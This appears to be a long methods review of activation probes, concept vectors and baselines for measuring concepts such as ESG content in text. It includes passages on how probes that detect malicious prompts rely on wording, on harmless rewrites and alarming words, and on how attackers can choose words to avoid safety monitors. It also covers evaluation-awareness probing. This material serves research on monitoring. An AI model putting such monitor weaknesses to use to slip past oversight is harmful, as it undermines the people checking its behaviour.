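A small number of labels from the right source changed the ranking again. Adding 32 examples from the test domains to the training data clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This supports the view that the probe's advantage in the ESG study came largely from having suitable labels. (The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers didn't give the fine-tuned models the same extra examples.)

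A cascade can help here, as it did for Gemini. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of conversations to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the same AUC as sending all of them. No combination beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B alone, but some came close with a fraction of the compute.

The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of the larger language models, provided that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the users.

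### When is each method worth its cost?

When no labelled texts are available, the obvious choice is to ask a model whether the concept is present, and for a familiar concept such as environmental content that may be enough. This also works with models available only as an online service, which usually don't expose their activations. According to UC San Diego, Beaglehole's team couldn't test their method on closed models such as Claude. A few dozen labelled texts are still worth collecting to check whether the threshold is in the right place.

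For someone with a few hundred labels and an archive to score, TF-IDF should come first because it runs on an ordinary computer in seconds. If it isn't accurate enough, an embedding model with logistic regression is a better next step than a probe, because it was about as accurate as a probe on the ESG data and requires no choice of layer or pooling. A probe is worth adding only if it beats the embedding model on held-out texts from the same archive.

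Fine-tuning a small classifier suits projects with at least a thousand labels and millions of texts to classify. It takes more work at the start, but it had the highest accuracy on all three ESG concepts and costs the least per text of the methods that use a language model.

Probes are hard to beat when a model is already reading the texts, but they can reuse its activations only for the text as users wrote it. Adding a wrapper around each message means running the model again, and leaving the wrapper out lowered the last-token probe's accuracy on governance by 3 to 5 points. The labels should come from real traffic where possible, and a stronger model should check the uncertain cases.

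An RFM makes sense when the same vector must both detect and steer a concept, or when there is reason to think the concept depends on a combination of directions. For detection alone, it offers little over a linear probe, and it needs a trained second stage to match the probe's accuracy.

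## Does the score show how much of a concept is present?

The accuracies compared so far measure only how often a method gets a yes-or-no label right. A researcher who wants to know whether companies write more about the environment than they did ten years ago needs a score that rises with the amount of environmental content. Linear probes and concept vectors both produce a continuous number, but it doesn't necessarily measure that amount. In an artificial test by Hazenoot and colleagues, the number rose with the share of ESG sentences in a paragraph, most reliably when the probe averaged over all tokens. They couldn't check the scores against human ratings of degree, because current ESG datasets have only yes-or-no labels.

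### Confidence and amount

Here are two invented sentences from annual reports:

> The group opened 14 stores, refinanced its debt, appointed a new finance director and cut its carbon emissions by 12%.

> We want every decision to be sustainable, so that we use our resources responsibly, limit our footprint and leave something that lasts.

The first sentence mentions the environment briefly but clearly. The second may be entirely about the environment, or it may be about running a durable business. Suppose 98 of 100 annotators would label the first sentence environmental, and 55 of 100 the second. A perfect classifier would give the sentences probabilities of 0.98 and 0.55, or log-odds of 3.9 and 0.2.

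The amounts are in the opposite order. About a quarter of the first sentence is about the environment. The second is either entirely about the environment or not about it at all, so the best guess for its share is 55%.

Training on yes-or-no labels does little to correct this, because a sentence with one environmental clause gets the same label as a sentence with four. Once both are clearly on the right side of the boundary, scoring the sentence with four clauses higher does little to reduce the training loss in either logistic or ridge regression.

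Amount and confidence are still related, because each additional mention of a concept is more evidence that it is present. If the odds start out even and each environmental phrase multiplies them by 5, the probability is 0.83 after one phrase, 0.96 after two and 0.99 after three. The log-odds rise in equal steps, to 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8, while the probability levels off. Log-odds are therefore the better candidate for measuring amount. But some phrases are stronger evidence than others. A single phrase that multiplies the odds by 1,000 adds 6.9 to the log-odds, more than four of the weaker phrases combined.

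### Does a longer vector mean more of the concept?

A linear score could measure how much of a concept is present, even though it wasn't trained to, if the language model encoded that amount as length along a direction. Researchers often assume something like this. According to *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), the projection of an activation onto a concept's direction approximates how much of the concept is present, and a negative projection indicates the concept's opposite, if it has one.

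The assumption goes back to a property that Anthropic's researchers called intensity as scaling. As quoted in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), they wrote that magnitude represents a feature's intensity "or perhaps the model's confidence in its presence". In their example, a text that is probably but not clearly about Monday tends to have a smaller component in the Monday direction. A day can't be more or less Monday, so the size of that component can only reflect confidence.

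For entities and for properties that don't come in degrees, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets magnitude as how much evidence the input gives for the property, or how salient the input makes it for predicting the next token. Environmental content does come in degrees, so the magnitude of its score could reflect the amount of content, the evidence for it, or both.

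Hewitt goes further and argues that researchers shouldn't rely on a vector's length to represent a concept's intensity at all. He trained a single steering vector $v$ and found four multipliers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$ such that adding each $\alpha_i v$ to the activations steered the model towards a different task, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. If length encoded intensity, a longer vector would have produced more of the same behaviour, but it produced a different one. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

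One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because he found them by optimisation, whereas a difference in means comes from the activations of real texts. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, that optimised vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it.

The objection is partly right when the goal is to measure texts. Hewitt changed activations and observed the output, while a probe only reads activations. His result doesn't show that real texts reach the four points along $v$ where the behaviour changes, and he accepts that linear probes work well and that some directions may be truly linear. But the result does show that finding a direction for a concept isn't enough to conclude that distance along it measures how much of the concept is present, so this has to be tested for each score.

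### What averaging does to the score

The way a score combines tokens also determines whether it can reflect amount. Take a text of $n$ equally long sentences, of which $k$ carry the concept. If tokens in concept sentences score $a$ on average, tokens in other sentences score $c$, and sentences don't affect each other, the mean-pooled score is

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{k\,a + (n-k)\,c}{n} = c + (a-c)\,\frac{k}{n}$$

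This is a straight line in $k/n$. The highest score behaves differently, because one strong sentence is enough to raise it. Suppose other sentences score 0 and the scores of concept sentences follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. On average, a paragraph of ten sentences then scores as follows:

| Concept sentences | Mean of sentence scores | Highest sentence score |
|---|---|---|
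| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The first concept sentence accounts for almost three quarters of the total rise in the highest score. The other nine together add 1.5.

Hazenoot and colleagues use the other version of max pooling, which takes the maximum of each number in the activation before applying the weights. Its scores are harder to predict, because adding a sentence to the end of a text can raise these maxima but never lower them, and a higher maximum lowers the score wherever the probe's weight is negative. Adding an environmental sentence to a paragraph could therefore lower its score.

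Mean pooling measures the share of a text that expresses the concept, so five environmental sentences in a ten-sentence statement give the same score as fifty in a hundred-sentence report. Multiplying the score by the text's length gives the total. In real text, each activation also depends on the earlier tokens, so the score is only approximately linear in the share.

### The mixture test

Hazenoot and colleagues tested their scores on paragraphs with a known number of concept sentences. They built each paragraph by joining ten labelled sentences from the 1,000 that the probe and the RFM hadn't trained on. For each combination of concept, model and method, they made 30 paragraphs with $k$ concept sentences for every $k$ from 0 to 10, or 330 in total. They placed each paragraph in the wrapper as if it were a single sentence, and scored it with the probe's log-odds or the average cosine of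 the RFM vectors.

They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the score and $k$, which is 1 if the score always rises with $k$ and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table gives the lowest and highest values over the twelve combinations of model and concept. "Mixed" leaves out paragraphs that have no concept sentences or only concept sentences.

| Method | 10 sentences | 10 sentences, mixed | 5 sentences |
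|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean pooling | 0.82–0.93 | 0.76–0.91 | 0.77–0.90 |
| Probe, best pooling for detection | 0.61–0.89 | 0.50–0.83 | 0.72–0.86 |
| RFM, mean of five vectors | 0.41–0.83 | 0.15–0.79 | 0.64–0.83 |

The mixed column matters because a method can get a fair correlation without measuring amount. A perfect yes-or-no detector, for example, would score 1 if a paragraph contains at least one concept sentence and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with $k$ would be 0.5 over all paragraphs, even though it would give a paragraph with one concept sentence the same score as a paragraph with ten. It would also give every mixed paragraph the same score.

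Leaving out the extremes lowers any correlation somewhat, because $k$ then varies less. If the score is a straight line in $k$ plus random noise, a correlation of 0.90 drops to about 0.86. The correlation for the mean-pooled probe on Llama-3.1-8B dropped by almost exactly this much for environmental content, from 0.896 to 0.859, so the probe's score seems to rise with $k$ over the whole range.

For environmental content, the correlation of the RFM score from Gemma-4-31B fell from 0.41 to 0.15, well below the 0.34 that the same calculation predicts. Yet these five vectors had an AUC of 0.983 for detecting single environmental sentences, the highest of any RFM average in the study. A score can therefore be excellent at detecting a concept but nearly useless for measuring how much of it is present.

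Most of the mean-pooled probe's advantage probably comes from the pooling rather than the probe. The RFM used only the last token. In the five combinations where the best probe for detection also used only the last token, the probe had the higher correlation in three and the RFM in two. Mean pooling wasn't always best. For social content on Qwen-3-14B, a max-pooled probe reached 0.863, compared with 0.852 for the mean-pooled probe.

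The test counts sentences with a positive label, so a passing mention of recycling counts as much as a sentence full of emissions figures. A rank correlation also can't show whether twice the score means twice the content. All paragraphs in a test have the same number of sentences, so the test doesn't show whether scores are comparable between short and long texts. The paragraphs are random collections of sentences from different documents. They reuse each environmental sentence about five times on average, which makes the confidence intervals somewhat too narrow.

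### Counting sentences instead

A researcher could also estimate how much of a text is environmental by scoring each sentence separately and adding up the probabilities. If the probabilities are accurate, their sum is the expected number of environmental sentences.

In cross-validation, the governance probe on Qwen-3-14B found 69% of the governance sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the others. If its errors are independent, counting its yes decisions in the ten-sentence paragraphs would give a correlation with $k$ of about 0.85. The mean-pooled probe on the same model reached 0.84. Hazenoot and colleagues didn't test counting, but it looks at least competitive with mean pooling, and it shows which sentences produced the result.

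The counts need a correction before anyone compares them across years or companies. Suppose 5% of the sentences in one archive are about governance and 10% in another. The probe would flag $0.69 \times 5 + 0.074 \times 95 = 10.5\%$ of the first and 13.6% of the second. A doubling would look like an increase of 30%, because most of the flagged sentences in the first archive are false alarms. Knowing both error rates lets us undo this:

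$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.105 - 0.074}{0.69 - 0.074} \approx 0.05$$

The correction works only if the error rates are the same in the new archive, which takes a labelled sample to check.

### Following a concept through a text

Averaging the score over a whole text hides where the concept occurs. To find where it occurs, Abdelwahab and colleagues had a language model write 50 stories for each of four concepts. Every story has three paragraphs of ten sentences, and the concept appears only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. A probe scored the text after each word, and the researchers averaged these scores across the stories.

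When the probe read only the latest token, its output rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below 0.5 afterwards. When it read the average of all activations so far, this pattern disappeared, because mean pooling gives every token equal weight. The first linking sentence is the eleventh sentence of the story, so only one sentence in eleven carries the concept at that point. By the end, two in thirty-two do.

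On short passages, the average over tokens usually worked better, as it did in the mixture test. The average reflects the share of the text so far that is about the concept, while the latest token mostly reflects the current sentence. A score read from the last token of a long report without a wrapper may therefore depend heavily on how the report ends.

The stories don't test intensity, because their labels record only whether each sentence has the concept. The language model that wrote the stories also assigned the labels, and Abdelwahab and colleagues kept only stories where the labels fitted the plan. A rise in the score from 0.6 to 0.9 within a sentence could mean that the character is becoming more ambitious, or just that the wording is becoming clearer.

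### Why zero has no meaning

A measure of amount should have a zero that means "none", but raw RFM scores don't. They are cosine similarities, which run from −1 to 1, but the twelve averages for the first vector lie between −0.052 and 0.034. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so these values are close to what chance would produce.

They can still rank sentences very well. For environmental content on Qwen-3-14B, the cosines average −0.010 with a standard deviation of only 0.005, and their AUC is 0.984. The concept makes up a small part of an activation that also encodes everything else about the sentence and the wrapper. For a concept vector $v$ of length 1, and with $b$ for the part that all activations in a layer share,

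$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{v \cdot b + v \cdot (h-b)}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The term $v \cdot b$ does not depend on the sentence, but it shifts all the scores up or down. On Qwen-3-8B, zero is 4.6 standard deviations below the average social score and 6.8 above the average governance score. If a positive score meant that the concept was present, almost every sentence would be social and almost none would be about governance. Dividing by $\lVert h \rVert$ causes another problem, because the cosine falls when anything other than the concept makes the activation longer.

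For their charts, Hazenoot and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest in each test set becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

$$s' = 2\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} - 1$$

Zero is then halfway between the lowest and highest raw scores. If the raw scores run from −0.03 to 0.01, a sentence with a raw score of −0.01 gets a 0. If another sentence with a raw score of 0.05 is added, the first sentence's rescaled score drops to −0.5. The researchers warn against interpreting this zero. Their thresholds for a yes were 0.19 for environmental content, 0.40 for social and 0.39 for governance.

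We could fix the scale with a set of reference texts, setting 0 at the average score of texts that certainly lack the concept and 1 at the average score of texts devoted to it. The scale would then stay the same when we score new texts, but a score of 0.5 wouldn't necessarily mean half as much of the concept as a score of 1.

### Checking scores against outside outcomes

Without human ratings, another option is to test whether a score predicts something that the concept should affect. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Measure*, did this with concept vectors that needed no labels. To measure how hawkish a text from the US Federal Reserve is, meaning how strongly it favours tight monetary policy, their method works like this:

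1. Place each of 64 randomly chosen texts in two prompts, one that asks which traits make it hawkish and one that asks which make it dovish.
2. Take the last token's activation in the last layer of Llama-2-Chat 13B for both, and subtract one from the other.
3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these 64 differences vary most. This is the concept vector.
4. Place every text in a neutral prompt that mentions both sides, and project its activation onto the vector.

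Before the analysis in step 3, Yang and colleagues shift the differences so that they average zero. This removes any change between the two prompts that is the same for every text. That shared change is the difference in means, the simplest candidate for a hawkish direction. The vector instead shows how the differences vary from text to text. This variation may well be related to hawkishness, but the method doesn't guarantee it. They inspect texts with extreme scores to decide which end of the scale is hawkish.

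They repeated three published studies and compared their scores with the original measures and with the same model's ratings from 0 to 100. The table gives t-statistics, which are estimated effects divided by their standard errors. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

| Concept and outcome | LLM-Measure | Model's rating | Original measure |
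|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkishness of 62 Fed press conferences, 10-year Treasury yield | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 (fine-tuned RoBERTa) |
| Innovation in companies' earnings calls, R&D spending | 10.2 | 11.4 | 3.2 (word list) |
| Information overload in 10,000 hotel reviews, helpfulness votes | −5.7 | 3.1 | −2.6 (topic model) |

The scores also depended less on wording than the model's ratings did. When Yang and colleagues rephrased the definition of information overload, the scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the model's ratings. Part of that gap may come from their settings, which let the model's ratings vary at random even when the prompt stays the same.

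A score can predict an outcome better without measuring the concept better. Treasury yields rose sharply in 2022 as the Fed fought inflation, so a score that only picked up talk of inflation would also predict them, and the regression has no control variables. The evidence from hotel reviews is even less clear. Yang and colleagues treat the positive effect of the model's ratings as a likely measurement error, because overload should make reviews less helpful. But they define a complex review in their prompt as comprehensive, detailed and nuanced, and travellers may well find such reviews helpful.

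Other measures have this kind of weakness too. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that measures generated by language models are already central to many claims in top journals, but the methods for validating them are still inconsistent and limited.

### Training on graded labels

The most direct way to measure how much of a concept is present is to train and test the probe on people's ratings of degree. A linear probe barely has to change, because ridge regression can predict any number. *Activations as Features* (2025) uses probes on activations to score essays. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained linear regressions to predict figures such as a county's unemployment or a firm's total assets, and the regressions were more accurate than the models' written answers. However, those figures describe a county or a firm, not how much a text says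 about a concept.

*BoRP* (2026) comes closer to measuring a concept. Human experts scored sessions for satisfaction against a rubric, and *BoRP* trains a regression to predict those scores from activations. The regression uses partial least squares, which finds directions that vary with the scores, because the directions with the most overall variation often reflect the topic. The length of the vector computed for each session correlated with intensity, so *BoRP* also gives the regression this length, which a cosine would discard.

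Most graded labels in the training data are middling scores, so a regression trained on them predicts values near the average. Suppose scores run from 1 to 5 with an average of 3, and the predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with them. In a simple linear model, sessions with a true score of 5 get an average prediction of $3 + 0.7^2 \times 2 \approx 4.0$, and those with a true score of 1 get 2.0. The average predictions keep the order of the true scores but are less extreme.

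The labels must also measure how much of the concept is present. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) compared language models' ratings of texts with human labels. The rank correlation was 0.87 to 0.95 for sentiment but only 0.24 to 0.38 for toxicity, possibly because the toxicity labels give the share of annotators who called a text toxic rather than how toxic it was. A mild insult that everyone recognises gets a higher label than a vicious remark that half the annotators miss. A probe trained on such labels would again measure confidence, even though the labels look like amounts of toxicity.

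## Does the score reflect the concept or something correlated with it?

Governance sentences often contain words such as "board" and "committee". A governance probe can therefore do well on test sentences whether it responds to oversight and accountability or only to those words. Test accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because the words correlate with the label in the test sentences too.

A score that reflects a correlated cue, such as words common in discussions of governance, can still be used to measure governance content in annual reports if the correlation holds in the reports being scored. But it isn't enough to show that the model represents governance, because the model might represent only the words.

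Even for measurement, a cue's relationship to the concept has to stay stable. Suppose a detector flags every sentence that contains "sustainable", a word that appears in 90% of environmental sentences and 1% of others. If 10% of the sentences in an archive are environmental, the detector flags 9.9% of the archive. Now suppose companies start writing about "sustainable growth" in profits, so that the word appears in 5% of the other sentences. The detector then flags 13.5%, an increase of more than a third, even though the share of environmental sentences hasn't changed. The problem is harder for safety monitors because attackers can choose their words to avoid detection.

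Different cues call for different controls:

| Possible source of a high score | Control |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and phrasing | A classifier that sees only the text; test examples with the same words in both classes |
| Topic | Testing on a topic left out of training |
| Text length | A classifier that sees only length; matching lengths between classes |
| Dataset style | Rewriting one class in the format of the other |
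| Wrapper | Repeating the test with several wrappers |
| Capacity of the probe | Training the same probe on arbitrary labels |
| Structure that exists before any training | The same model with random weights |

### Vocabulary and phrasing

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests. On new prompts from the training datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

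Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording, because two classifiers can reach the same decisions in different ways. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o make the malicious prompts harmless without changing their grammar or length, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of two datasets, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them correctly, so the original phrasing had evidently been enough to trigger a detection. Single words could also trigger one, since the probes flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

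The training data probably caused much of this. If "How to make a" appears mostly in malicious training prompts, a probe has no reason to ignore it. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, avoids the problem by using the same alarming words in both classes, so that a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on this set and always tested them on kinds of prompt left out of training. As a control, he trained a classifier on sequences of three to five characters from the prompts. He then applied both, without retraining, to OR-Bench, where toxic prompts appear alongside harmless ones that sound harmful. The AUCs were:

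| | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

On XSTest, the probes clearly used more than the characters in the prompt. On OR-Bench, their lead shrank to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the two methods' uncertainty intervals overlap. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm.

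Even the lead on XSTest doesn't show that the probes detect harm itself, because the character classifier had only 450 prompts to learn word meanings from. An embedding model, which matched the probes on the ESG data, would be a harder baseline to beat. With any baseline, it helps to set the required lead in advance, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires a probe to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

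A probe can also fail on a new dataset because its threshold doesn't transfer. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one set of malicious prompts and tested them on two others, where they caught between 0 and 43%. These test sets contain only malicious prompts, so the result depends entirely on the threshold. Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of toxic prompts on OR-Bench, although the same probes still ranked prompts better than chance. Wang and colleagues' rewriting experiment is therefore stronger evidence that their probes rely on phrasing than the low detection rates are.

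### Rewording the text

In some rewording tests, researchers retrain the probe on the reworded text, and in others they reuse the original probe. If the original probe's accuracy drops, it may only have learned the wrong cue, whereas a drop after retraining means that the classes have become harder to separate in the activations.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained probes. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They also measured each version's perplexity, which is higher when a model finds the text less predictable.

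On simple statements in their original form, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96, as did the model's own true-or-false answer. Both AUCs fell as perplexity rose, and the model's answer fell about one and a half times as steeply as the probe's. Probes on most other models also got worse. The decline was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent for Gemma-3 4B. The decline was no less steep when the test included only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

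Haller and colleagues conclude that how models encode a statement's truth depends on how closely it resembles their training data. But some of the decline may come from the text itself, because heavy typos can make a statement hard for anyone to judge, and machine translation can change its meaning. Either way, a probe validated on clean English may do worse on scanned reports full of text-recognition errors, and retraining it on those reports might not restore its accuracy.

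Negation shows why retraining matters. Levinstein and Herrmann found that truthfulness probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues later retrained a nonlinear probe on negated statements and saw no loss of AUC. The activations still separated true statements from false ones, so the earlier failure came from the probes.

### Text length and dataset style

Researchers have used probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Test prompts tend to be multiple-choice questions and users' prompts tend to be informal, so a probe could succeed by detecting the format. It could also use prompt length. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) started from data in which the median test prompt had 248 characters and the median user prompt had 113.

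One remedy is to compare the probe with a classifier given only the cue. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) did this with prompt length and special tokens. Devbunova instead removed the difference in length by dividing the test prompts into 30 length ranges and drawing as many user prompts as test prompts from each, which left 1,076 prompts of each type.

To separate format from purpose, she also had a language model rewrite user prompts as test questions. For the opposite combination, informal text from a test, she used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark. She then trained one probe on the usual contrast, between standard test questions and informal user prompts, and another on all four kinds. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as a test:

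| Prompts | Trained on the usual contrast | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Dialogue openings from a benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Informal user prompts | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User prompts rewritten as test questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe detected the test format almost perfectly but barely detected the prompt's purpose. Formal language was not the cue, because the probe still classified nearly all user prompts as ordinary use when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the test format.

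Devbunova takes the second probe's success as evidence that it learned the underlying concept, but this evidence is weak because she trained and tested the probe on prompts from the same sources. It could have learned to recognise dialogue openings from that one benchmark. Testing it on a benchmark left out of training would show whether it learned anything more general. The labels also record where a prompt came from, which its text may not reveal. If a user's question looks exactly like a test question, calling it a test is reasonable, even though that contradicts the label.

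### Topic

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a linear probe for Gemma-3-27B's preferences. The model chose between pairs of tasks, and its choices gave each of 10,000 tasks a preference score. The probe predicted the scores of new tasks from the model's activations, with a correlation of 0.86.

The model usually chose mathematics and avoided harmful requests, so a probe that recognised only the topic could still do well. To check for this, the researcher sorted the tasks into 12 topics, trained the probe on 11 and tested it on the twelfth. The correlation was still 0.82. A probe on the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, reached 0.63, and one on sentence embeddings of the task text reached 0.35.

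Given these results, topic is unlikely to explain most of the probe's success. But the comparison with embeddings may exaggerate the difference, because the embedding model was far smaller than Gemma-3-27B.

Another test changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Instructions such as "You hate cheese" altered the model's choices, and on tasks related to the instruction, changes in its choices correlated with changes in the probe's score at 0.95. The tasks' wording stayed the same, so it can't explain this correlation. But when the model played a sadist who enjoyed harmful requests, the correlation between the probe's scores and the model's preferences was −0.16.

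The same control works for concepts in text. If an environmental probe were trained on reports by mining and energy companies, testing it on reports by banks would show whether it relies on the vocabulary of those industries.

### How much does the wrapper change the result?

A wrapper is the same for every text, so it can't separate the classes by itself, but it affects what the last activation contains.

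Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven wrappers on governance with three models, using the same training and test sentences each time. One wrapper was just the bare sentence, one asked a short question, and five included a definition of governance. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst wrapper, in percentage points:

| Method | Qwen-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-31B |
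|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, first vector | 9.0 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| RFM, mean of five vectors | 8.2 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Linear probe, last token | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

For the concept vectors, the choice of wrapper mattered more than the choice between an RFM and a probe, which differed by 4.3 points on average in the main comparison.

Hazenoot and colleagues attribute the largest differences to whether the wrapper defines the concept. That fits the two smaller models, where every wrapper with a definition beat both wrappers without one. It doesn't fit the RFM results on Gemma-4-31B, where the short question gave the first vector an accuracy of 80.8%, higher than two of the five wrappers with a definition. A small change in wording, asking the model to reason step by step before its final answer rather than just to answer, also changed accuracy by up to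 5.6 points for concept vectors on Gemma-4-31B, but by at most 2.2 points on the smaller models.

Mean pooling is probably more stable because it includes the sentence's own tokens. A question that comes after the sentence can't affect those tokens' activations, but it does affect the last token's.

Researchers should choose the wrapper using validation data, not the test sentences, and then keep it fixed. They also shouldn't combine scores from different wrappers in one time series, because a wrapper that defines governance as board structures and ethics codes tests for a different concept than one that contains only the word "governance".

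### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

A flexible probe might succeed because it has learned the task from the labels, using activations that merely identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task:

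| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could have memorised most of the tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular form of regularisation, didn't reliably do so.

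Selectivity can also change conclusions about layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage comes from easier access to the identity of each word.

This control needs adapting for concepts in whole texts. Random tags work for words because the same words recur in the test data. Most sentences occur only once, so a probe trained on random sentence labels should score at chance on new sentences, however flexible it is. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels, which can reveal errors such as test sentences leaking into training, but not whether the probe relied on something correlated with the concept.

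A more informative control uses labels that depend only on the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether each activation helps the model solve a task when researchers insert it elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe might only detect position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so the labels still correlate with position but with nothing else about the activations. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.28 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

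For annual reports, the equivalent would be to assign each company a random label. If a probe trained on some of each company's sentences can predict the label for the rest, the activations identify the company, and a probe for environmental content could use that information too. Putting all of a company's sentences in either the training set or the test set prevents this.

A weakness of control tasks is that selectivity depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that was 74% accurate on random tags, which suggests low selectivity, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Activations contain word identity, and the easier it is to read, the easier the random tags are to learn.

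Comparisons with arbitrary labels can also show that a change isn't specific to the concept being studied. In Tsatsos's experiments, distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. He built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These directions rotated by similar amounts, so the change wasn't specific to safety.

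### Models with random weights

If a probe works equally well on an untrained model, its success can't be due to anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper gives a similar example in which a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance, using activations from a version of BERT, an older language model, whose weights were random.

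Layers with random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so the average activation of a review depends on whether it contains "awful" or "wonderful". A probe can learn which vectors go with which label, much as a word-count classifier does.

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, used this control for probes that detect a text's genre from the activations of Mistral-7B. The best F1 was 0.98 on texts written by a language model and 0.71 on web pages, and probes on a randomly initialised copy did worse on both. This shows that training made genre easier to read from the activations, but it isn't enough to support the researchers' conclusion that their probes don't depend on spurious correlations. Training may also have made topic and vocabulary easier to read, and these often correlate with genre. Ruling them out would require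 a text-only baseline or texts matched for topic.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

If a probe passes all these controls, the concept can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it for anything. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) cites Yonatan Belinkov's warning, in a 2022 review of probing, that probes establish correlation rather than causation. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of syntax probes did not explain how well models did on targeted tests of syntax.

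A governance score is just as useful for measuring text even if the model ignores governance when it writes. To support a claim about how the model works, researchers need an intervention such as steering.

In the preference study, the researcher added the probe's direction to the activations of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, for pairs where the model had no firm preference. This changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, while random directions had an average effect close to zero. The direction can therefore influence choices, though only modestly. Even a strong effect wouldn't prove that the model normally relies on the direction, because an intervention can activate pathways that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

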